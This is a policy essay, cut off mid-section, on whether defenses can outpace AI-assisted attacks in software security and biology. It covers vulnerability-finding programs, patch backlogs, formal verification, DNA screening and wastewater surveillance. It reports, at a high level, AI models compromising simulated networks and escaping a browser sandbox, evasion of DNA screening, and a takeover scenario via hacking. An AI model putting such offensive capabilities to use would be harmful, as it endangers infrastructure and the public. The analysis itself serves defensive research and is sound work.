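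Good defenses can sometimes turn a threat that spreads into one that stays local. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others, and guessed that indoor filters and ultraviolet light might cut that to nine or fewer. At nine, the third round of infections still reaches 729 people, compared with 5,832 at 18. Outbreaks die out without further help once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If the average is half a new case, a single infection leads to an average of two cases in total, counting the first. On Buterin's numbers, air cleaning alone wouldn't bring the average below one, so he would combine it with early detection and fast vaccines.

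### Weakest links and best shots

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Hirshleifer classified public goods by how people's contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. But under a weakest-link rule the community gets only as much as the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule it gets as much as the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied this to computer security, using a city's defenses as an example. Contributions add up if the strength of the wall depends on everyone's work. The weakest link matters if the enemy climbs over the lowest point, and the best shot matters if the city has several walls and only the highest counts.

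Keeping dangerous pathogens from escaping is a weakest-link problem, because it depends on the least careful laboratory. Keeping intruders out of a company's network is often one too, since a single employee's laptop may let them in. Slowing an epidemic is closer to a sum of many efforts, because every filtered room and vaccinated person prevents some infections, but none is decisive. Designing a vaccine is a best-shot problem, because one good design is enough. Fixing software starts as a best-shot problem, because one capable programmer can write the fix, but it can become a weakest-link problem on a shared network if everyone has to install it.

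According to Hirshleifer, people tend to undersupply best-shot goods more than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less. Someone who neglects a weakest link loses protection along with everyone else, but anyone can hope that somebody else will design the vaccine. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern of free riding in laboratory experiments.

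These results are mixed for d/acc. The defenses that are easiest to copy are also the ones people are most inclined to leave to others. The encouraging result about weakest links assumes that everyone wants protection, which is true of a careless laboratory but not of a terrorist. If anyone can use AI to make a pathogen, safety depends on the restraint of every person with access, including those who want to cause harm.

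Varian also found that when members face different costs, a larger group is more reliable if their contributions add up, because it probably includes someone who can do the work cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, a larger group is less reliable, because it probably includes someone for whom protection is very expensive. If the members are identical, group size makes no difference under that rule. Since the added risk comes from differences between members, giving good security tools to the smallest hospitals may do more than improving the best-protected ones. This supports d/acc's emphasis on spreading defenses widely.

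### What AI changes

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that attackers used to lack talent because most skilled people don't want to be criminals. He says AI lets criminals buy that skill, so the scale of an attack depends more on money, which successful attacks bring in. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers.

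AI also reduces the time and money each attempt takes. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes language models that take seconds to write plausible but false security reports, which experts then spend hours or days checking. It also cites research on malicious code disguised as a bug fix, where attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending and automated defenses caught around 62 percent of attempts. If each disguised fix had an independent 38 percent chance of getting past such a defense, and no human reviewer caught any, an attacker who submitted five would get at least one through 91 percent of the time.

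Defenders' costs matter just as much as attackers'. Varian's paper ends with a rough model of a contest between an attacker and a defender. It compares the defender's cost of effort, divided by what the defender would lose in a failure, with the attacker's cost of effort, divided by what the attacker would gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. Suppose that effort costs each side $1 a unit, the defender would lose $100 and the attacker would gain $50. The ratios are 0.01 and 0.02, so the attacker gives up. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 40 cents, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.008 and the attacker no longer gives up. If AI then halves the defender's cost, the defender's ratio falls to 0.005 and the attacker gives up again. Real contests won't switch so neatly, but the example shows why evidence that AI helps attackers isn't enough to tell which side gains.

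AI has made some defensive work much easier. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by international experts, describes a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Together, the finalists' AI systems found 77 percent and patched 61 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code. But defenders only benefit from such tools if they adopt them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that operators of critical systems struggle to do so because there is no standard way to check that an AI tool is reliable. Attackers can use unreliable tools because they can try again when one fails.

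Nobody has good figures yet for the overall effect. According to the 2026 report, AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, mostly by speeding up existing methods, but its effect on how often attacks happen is unknown. A rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

### Where defenders have the advantage

Layered defenses make an attacker succeed several times in a row. The 2025 update notes that attacks commonly take several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker. If a hospital has three layers of protection and each stops 90 percent of the attempts that reach it, 0.1 percent get through, as in the first example. Two more such layers cut this to 0.001 percent, which lowers the chance of a breach somewhere from near certainty to 10 percent.

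Attackers' gains at each layer also multiply. If AI lets attackers past each layer 20 percent of the time instead of 10, about 0.03 percent of attempts get through all five, and the chance of at least one breach among the 10,000 hospitals rises to 96 percent. The layers also have to fail for different reasons. If all five accept the same password, an attacker who steals it can get past all of them.

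Defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that gave AI defenders this advantage. In each of 23 matches, two teams of AI agents received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had 15 minutes and two agents, one to protect its own machine and one to break into the opponent's. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent got only the target's address. Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases, and attackers broke into the target in 13.

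This result is a less clear win for defense than it sounds, because fixing one flaw doesn't make a machine safe, whereas exploiting one can be enough to break in. When the researchers also required defenders to keep the machine's services running, the defenders' successes fell to 11, and when they had to keep every intruder out as well, to 7. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 13, though with so few cases the comparison could easily miss a sizable advantage for either side. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025 that is well behind current ones, and the two lead authors worked at Alias Robotics, whose agent software they were testing. The paper presents its result as evidence against an attacker's advantage, but it is better evidence that which side does better depends on what defenders have to achieve.

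Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems before attackers do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* recommends this because existing defensive tools find many flaws but poorly predict which ones attackers will use.

Defenders are also more numerous, and they can copy each other's fixes. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had a perfect bug finder, developers would run it before releasing their code and attackers would find nothing to exploit. His host, Rob Wiblin, doubted that this would apply to people as well as machines. Engineers can change a program almost as soon as they learn of a flaw, but they can't rewrite everyone's body to resist a new disease. Wiblin granted that air cleaning partly avoids the problem because it doesn't require changing anyone's body.

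Mowshowitz is skeptical even about software. He thinks attackers can use automated tools to concentrate on one target, and that few important places will ever be completely secure. He also thinks that if everyone gets the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching, so he wants defenders to have a better model first. The previous section's scaling result also allows for a dangerous period before defenders find nearly every flaw. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1*, which rejects the idea of a single balance, argues that people usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong. They can't safely do that when an early failure might be a catastrophe, because even a fix that can be copied everywhere helps only those who survive until somebody finds it.

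### Can strong cyber defense make up for weak biological defense?

AI may favor attackers in biology even if it favors defenders in software. Wiblin asked Buterin about an argument from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who expects AI to speed up research in every direction. Dai argued that if just one of those directions gives attackers a large enough advantage, it could cause human extinction. Buterin replied that fields where defense is strong can compensate for fields where it is weak. He said that although cannon defeated castles, it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did a thousand years ago.

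Whether one defense can make up for the lack of another depends on whether an attacker has to get past both. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at hacking and, independently, a 10 percent chance of succeeding with a pathogen. If either is enough to cause a disaster, the risk is 19 percent, and perfect cyber defense only reduces it to 10 percent. If the attacker needs both, perhaps because the pathogen is in a laboratory secured by a computer system, the risk is 1 percent, and perfect cyber defense reduces it to zero.

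Buterin is more convincing when he points out that fixing cybersecurity would rule out the scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over by breaking into computers. His cannon example is about conquest. An invader has to defeat the whole defense and then hold the land, so a strong navy or a loyal population can make up for weak walls, but an attacker who only wants to kill people doesn't have to hold any land. Nuclear weapons also fit his claim poorly, since countries rely mainly on the threat of retaliation to prevent a nuclear attack, which does little against an attacker nobody can identify.

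*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* states the objection as a "single domain theorem" that if attackers can win in one field that is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defense fails. This is true by definition, because "sufficient" means that no other defense would stop them, so the disagreement is over whether any field is sufficient. The essay rates biology as currently favoring attackers strongly and cyber as favoring them moderately, though it calls these ratings speculative.

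General resilience gives Buterin's claim some support. Stored food and local electricity would help people stay at home during a plague as well as after a cyberattack, though they would limit deaths without preventing the outbreak. For the most dangerous threats, d/acc can't rely on doing well on average, because progress in defending software doesn't make up for weak defenses in biology. It needs an adequate defense in every field where a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe.

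## Can the world's software be secured before AI attackers exploit it?

D/acc has its best chance of an adequate defense in software, because developers can copy a fix to a billion machines at almost no cost. But a fix protects a machine only after someone has found and confirmed the flaw, then written, released and installed the fix. AI has made finding flaws very fast. The other steps still depend largely on people, many of them volunteers, and attackers can use similar AI in the meantime.

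### From discovery to installation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spent the past year searching open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) for security flaws. Much of the work used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company at first kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws.

| Stage | Flaws, as of November 2, 2026 |
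| --- | --- |
| Claude reports a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 |
| The program's maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers reply | 3,635 |
| The maintainers release a patch | 629 |

Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at their request. Only about one reported flaw in eight has a patch, partly because some reports are recent and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. But *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, also described overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked the company to slow down.

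*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the number of patched flaws at 421 in late August. Maintainers patched another 208 over the next ten weeks, or about three a day. At that pace, they would need four years to patch the rest of the flaws Anthropic has already reported. Claude found almost 12,000 more possible flaws in the same ten weeks.

Many of these flaws matter less than the totals suggest. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two classes, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool found in a huge number of devices, received five reports, one of which was a real security flaw. The outside firms confirm 94 percent of what they review, but Anthropic's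 *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that figure to include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

AI systems can write patches quickly. In DARPA's 2025 AI contest, competing systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Human maintainers took about two weeks to fix each serious flaw that Mythos Preview found.

Installing patches is slower still. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches estimated that organizations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as under active attack. ActiveState, which sells tools for managing open-source software, puts the average for critical flaws above 60 days. Meanwhile, Google's security firm Mandiant found that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Together, the Verizon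 and Mandiant figures suggest that even before current AI models existed, attackers had about seven weeks in which most of these flaws were still open.

The patch itself helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the weakness was. The security researcher Himanshu Anand claims that AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anand calls this policy dead, citing a bug that ten unrelated researchers found within six weeks. But such overlapping discoveries favor defenders.

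### What the defenders' tools have achieved

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. (The *International AI Safety Report* gives lower percentages for the final because it uses an earlier count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected.) The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for such flaws.

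DARPA's much-quoted cost of $152 is for one successful task, such as demonstrating a flaw or submitting a patch. The seven teams often completed the same tasks, so each repaired flaw cost more than $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists total spending of $359,000, which works out to roughly $6,600 for each flaw that at least one team patched. That is still cheap compared with the rewards companies pay for a single serious flaw, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The tools also worked outside the contest, where DARPA offered the finalists further prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The finalists had found 83 such flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

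Companies that own their code and pay people to fix it have done better than volunteers. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to its Mythos Preview model, and within a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated serious. Mozilla has published one of the few counts of repairs. It fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model for version 148. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so the repairs reached users quickly.

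OpenAI runs a rival program called Daybreak. Its scanning tool had covered more than 30,000 codebases by June, and human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). The company also reports 500,000 fixes, but software counted those automatically, so the smaller number is safer to use.

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits set up Patch the Planet, which sends open-source maintainers finished repairs and experts to check them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 accepted patches across 19 projects after the first week. An undated later page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects, with 661 patches written and 458 accepted. The accepted patches equal about a quarter of the issues, twice the share in Anthropic's count. The comparison is rough, because the two companies count different things and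 both report their own results, but it fits the idea that maintainers need labor more than reports.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a much shorter record as a defensive tool. During testing it found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company was reporting them to the maintainers. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's repair totals combine all its models, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws Astra has helped to fix.

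### What the same models can do in an attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network that an intruder must complete 32 steps to take over. A human expert needs about 20 hours. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. OpenAI later reported seven of ten for its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few attempts, the difference between two and three is noise, but the rise to seven probably reflects real improvement within a few months.

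A simulation may be a fair guide to how an attack would unfold at a small water utility that nobody is monitoring, but it is a poor guide for a bank whose night-shift analysts can notice an intruder and cut off access.

### Memory-safe languages

A patch removes one flaw. Three older ideas could remove whole classes of flaws, or limit what an attacker gains from them.

The first concerns the choice of programming language. Much of the code in operating systems, browsers and network equipment is in C or C++, which allow a faulty program to read or write outside the memory it set aside for a piece of data. Attackers can use such errors to take control of a machine. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. Rust does so mainly by rejecting the faulty code before it runs. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 percent of serious flaws in large C and C++ products to memory errors.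 Memory errors also make up about two thirds of the flaws that Anthropic lists with public records in CVE, the standard catalog of known flaws.

Google got most of the benefit of memory-safe languages by using them for new parts of Android and leaving most of the old code alone. Flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024.

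AI may now make mass rewriting possible too. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, ported its 535,496 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. They averaged almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than a human team could write. But Bun belongs to Anthropic, and it has full-time developers who know it well and a large set of tests for checking the result. Much of the old code that runs factories and hospitals has no such owner, developers or tests.

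Rewriting software in Rust also doesn't guarantee that it is secure. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks in sections marked "unsafe", which a hurried translation may use heavily, and logic errors are possible in any language. Mythos Preview found one in how wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices, checked certificates. The error would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, and Rust's checks would probably not have caught it.

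### Isolation

Engineers isolate parts of a system because they expect some flaws to remain. A modern browser runs websites in separate compartments with few privileges, so an intruder who takes over one compartment needs at least one more flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Combined with good monitoring, isolation can limit an otherwise disastrous break-in to minor damage.

The software that isolates compartments can have flaws too. Anthropic's list of flaws includes one in Firecracker, Amazon's tool for keeping cloud customers apart, which is written in Rust. In OpenAI's tests, Astra chained several flaws to escape a browser's compartment. Isolation is therefore most dependable when the software enforcing it is small enough for someone to check all of it.

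### Formal verification

The best-known barrier of this kind is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory and decides which other programs may communicate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. Testing and use had revealed 16 defects before the proof work began, which then uncovered 144 more.

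Formally verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. DARPA later paid for a test in which engineers rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software around seL4. Hired attackers were given control of one compartment of the helicopter's mission computer but couldn't reach the flight controls.

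AI suits formal verification unusually well because a small program can mechanically check each proof and reject the bad ones, so a model's failed attempts do no harm. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin* (2026), which summarizes a post Buterin wrote in May, names two projects, evm-asm and ArkLib, that already apply formal verification to parts of Ethereum. However, there isn't yet a well-established cost per line for AI-assisted proof to compare with seL4's.

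Even if AI greatly reduced the work of proving software correct, most software would remain unproven. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on its proof, not counting the tools. At that rate per line, the Linux kernel, with around 40 million lines, would take about 50,000 person-years, and still 500 if AI cut the work a hundredfold. Buterin proposes thoroughly verifying only a "secure core", a small set of components that a system has to trust, and isolating the rest.

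### Old devices, unpaid maintainers and wrong specifications

None of this helps a device that no longer gets updates. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when roughly two in five Windows PCs still ran it. Routers, medical scanners and factory controllers often stay in use after their manufacturers stop supporting them. Owners can replace these machines or isolate them from the internet, but first they have to know they have them. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes water and electricity providers as short of the money, staff and time to do this work. OpenAI has offered organizations like these $1 billion in help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credit is useful for finding flaws but can't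 be spent on replacement equipment such as a new pump controller.

The shortage of maintainers predates AI. A Linux Foundation and Harvard study cited by OpenAI found that in 94 percent of the widely used projects it examined, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the year's new code. AI-generated false bug reports add to maintainers' workload. In March 2026, HackerOne paused its bounty program, which pays people for finding flaws in internet software, because flaws were being found faster than maintainers could fix them.

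Overwork is itself a security risk. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer found, by luck, a back door in xz, a compression tool in most versions of Linux. The person who planted it had spent about two years helping xz's exhausted volunteer maintainer and had earned the right to publish new versions. A better bug finder might have caught the back door, but the maintainer would still have needed trustworthy help.

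A subtler weakness of formal verification is that people can fail to prove a property that matters. Researchers had proved important properties of the handshake that secures Wi-Fi connections, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it by tricking devices into reinstalling an encryption key already in use. The proofs were correct, but they didn't cover when a device should install a key. Buterin concedes that a proof gives no protection against a failure nobody thought to rule out. AI can suggest properties to prove, but someone still has to decide whether the list is complete.

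### Will AI end up favoring defenders?

In the same May post, Buterin rejected the view that "with AI-assisted bug finding, secure code will be impossible," as quoted in Coinpedia's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin Explains How AI Could Make Smart Contracts Truly Secure*. He now adds proofs of the most important parts of the code to the pre-release bug search he described to 80,000 Hours. According to iProUP, an Argentine business site, he said in September that he was betting about 90 percent of his net worth on AI not destroying the security of cryptocurrency. The bet is better evidence of his sincerity than of cryptocurrency's security, since most of his fortune was presumably in cryptocurrency already.

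He doesn't think the world is ready. This autumn he supported a decision by Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, to leave advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. He argued that the world needs as much time as possible to review old code and verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrive. He considers restrictions on what a model can do much less harmful than restrictions on who may use it. So even his optimistic case depends on someone slowing the spread of offensive skills for a while.

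Ramez Naam, a technologist who favors wide access to AI at least as strongly as Buterin does, has a similar view of the long run but is more pessimistic about the next few years. In *Plural AI* (2026), he expects intrusions to get worse first, because attackers adapt quickly and defenders take time to deploy their defenses. The patching figures support this. A skeptic could also doubt that security will improve even in the long run. Programmers now use AI to write code faster than anyone reviews it, so new flaws may appear as quickly as old ones disappear. Attackers can also get in without a flaw in the code, by stealing a password, deceiving an employee or perhaps breaking the cryptography.

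The best test would be to search the same programs again with each stronger model. If a new model finds few serious flaws in code already fixed with the previous model's help, the flaws are running out and Buterin is probably right about that code. If every model finds hundreds more, defenders are only keeping pace. Firefox's jump to 271 is consistent with either possibility, because Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than the model before it.

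For now, the answer depends on whose software it is. A browser with paid engineers and automatic updates can probably become safer even as attackers improve, but a town's water controls, which run code that nobody maintains, will probably become less safe. D/acc needs to protect systems like the town's too.

The early-access programs also fit d/acc poorly because two companies decide who gets the best defensive tools. OpenAI's specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 percent of requests for advanced security work in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent, and Daybreak Blue, the version for the broader group of approved defenders, answered 2 percent. Much of the refused work would be equally useful to attackers, so the limits have a purpose. But a security architect told ITPro for *OpenAI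 has paused work on its Astra AI model* that the limits had also kept Hugging Face's responders from using leading models during the July attack on the company.

### From November 2023 to late 2026

Most of the basic methods existed when Buterin wrote his first essay. Rust was in wide use, browsers isolated websites, and the seL4 proof was 14 years old. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which feeds programs huge numbers of odd inputs to make them crash, had helped fix about 10,000 security flaws in 1,000 projects over seven years. AI played a small part in this. DARPA had announced its contest but not held it, and OpenAI was offering $1 million in grants for ideas about AI and cyber defense.

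In late 2026, AI finds large numbers of software flaws and writes many usable patches, though people still have to check both. It can translate a large program into a safer language under favorable conditions. AI-assisted proof is used on a few small, critical components.

The strongest tools reach few of the people who need them. Anthropic expanded from about 50 partner organizations to roughly 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened three tiers of access to qualified security professionals. Patch the Planet covers 65 open-source projects out of millions. The seven systems from DARPA's contest match d/acc most closely, because the teams agreed to release them as open source for anyone to run without permission. *SoK* (2026) explains that the teams built them for C and Java programs. Maintainers also still have to find time to read the patches.

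## Can biological defense keep pace with AI-assisted attack?

A vaccine takes far longer to arrive than a software patch, and people have to agree to take it. Biological defense therefore depends heavily on equipment that is already in place when an outbreak starts. How much equipment a country needs depends partly on how many people could start an outbreak, and AI may be raising that number.

### How much AI helps a novice

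The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial run by the Massachusetts nonprofit Active Site. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

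Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

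The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent in the two groups. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The result is weak evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

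One of the trial's researchers said the models often gave plausible but wrong answers, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND later studied the participants' chats. Their analysis found that frequent bad advice was part of the problem, along with the novices' lack of hands-on skill, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can probably reduce bad advice faster than they can teach manual skill through a screen.

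Models do much better on written tests. On SecureBio's 322-question test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22 percent on the parts they took. The Hindustan Times article reports that novices with AI scored 28 percent and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, so the novices got much less out of the models than the models could produce. Better interfaces or automation might narrow that gap. Hong's participants had to do everything by hand, but Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent.

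### What developers say about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with creating new ones. In June 2026 the company judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5.

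These findings are a company's judgments about its own products. "Treating" a model as CB-1 is a precaution. It shows which protections the company applied, but not how many people could make a weapon with the model's help. The CB-2 judgment is even harder to check, because the most direct test would be to make a new weapon, which nobody can do responsibly. In an outside review of the public evidence for a later version, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out how much the assessment depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labor. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

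Real attacks provide little evidence of how much AI helps attackers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, which makes it even harder to tell whether AI is lowering them. If AI is giving would-be attackers skills they used to lack, the statistics may not show it until an attack succeeds. Natural pandemics and laboratory accidents would justify most of the defenses below whether or not AI is lowering the barriers.

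### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order custom DNA online. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. The biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed making this screening universal. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he projected that secure, universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. Esvelt co-founded the foundation behind SecureDNA, a screening system that he says will be free for suppliers.

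In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA screening programs missed many of them. After developers updated the programs, they caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. This result was encouraging, but the study tested digital protein designs, not real orders. The study also helps explain why the United States planned to stop relying on whether a sequence resembles one on a list. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from October 13 suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before that date, the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance.

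On November 5 the US government went further and told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. The rule takes effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt also welcomed the rule but thought some of its terms left room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule doesn't cover the many desktop machines already in laboratories. The agency in charge hasn't received enough money for the job.

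The largest gap in the US DNA screening policy is that it covers only federal grantees. NTI says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could close this gap with text already written. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

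Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the Hong trial, hopes that more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen orders by 2030, and that 90 percent will recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even 80 percent would give poor protection if buyers knew which suppliers did not screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore also want published information to leave attackers unsure which companies might let a dangerous order through.

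### Finding an outbreak in wastewater

Most wastewater testing looks for particular germs, such as the virus that causes Covid. Esvelt proposes instead sequencing all the genetic material in samples and searching for fragments that grow exponentially more common. This could detect a virus nobody had seen before. Enough people must be infected for the fragments to stand out from everything else in the sewage, but comparing several cities or airports can reveal the pattern sooner than monitoring one.

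Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow fast. If cases double every three days, acting two weeks sooner means starting with about one twenty-fifth as many cases. But the warning achieves nothing if officials wait for hospitals to fill before they respond.

In 2022 Esvelt thought the United States could monitor all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at the world's main air hubs might cost tens of millions. By 2023 the CDC's wastewater program covered roughly two in five US residents, but it tested only for germs on a set list. By 2025 SecureBio, which Esvelt also co-founded, was sequencing sewage from several American cities without limiting the search to listed germs. That is enough to test the method, but it is much smaller than the national system he described.

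### Cleaning indoor air

An infected person breathes out tiny droplets that can float for hours. In well-mixed air, the concentration of virus depends on how fast people breathe it out divided by how fast it is removed. If an office already replaces its air twice an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of four more changes, the concentration falls to a third. Far-ultraviolet light also lowers the concentration by killing germs in the air. Unlike light from older germicidal lamps, it can be used in occupied rooms because its wavelength is too short to pass through the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye.

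Far-ultraviolet lamps have performed very well in the laboratory. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that they removed over 98 percent of airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber within minutes. But Esvelt acknowledged that year that nobody had yet measured how much the lamps reduce infection among people. Results for related equipment vary widely. Older ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling cut the spread of tuberculosis from a South African hospital ward to guinea pigs by about 80 percent. In 2025 Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues reported that ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes made no significant difference on their trial's main measure of respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis suggested a reduction of about 12 percent. Cleaner air in shared areas doesn't prevent the infections that residents catch in their bedrooms or from staff who lean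 close to them.

During the pandemic, Richard Corsi and Jim Rosenthal popularized a cheap air filter made from a household fan and furnace filters. It costs around $100 and can clean the air in a large classroom several times an hour, but it is bulky and rather noisy. Far-ultraviolet lamps, by contrast, cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters in 2022. Esvelt expected employers to pay for them because infectious disease costs employers about $2,000 per worker each year. If ten people work in those 100 square meters, the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of their illness to pay for themselves. Esvelt's plan therefore depends on much cheaper lamps, which he hoped efficient LEDs would provide.

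Adoption is mostly up to building owners. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society of ventilation engineers, published a standard for how much clean air a room needs to limit infection. It is binding only where a public authority or an owner adopts it. When Esvelt wrote, the main American and international bodies set safety limits for far-ultraviolet light that differed about twentyfold, and he wanted further safety studies before anyone raised the limits.

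### Protective masks

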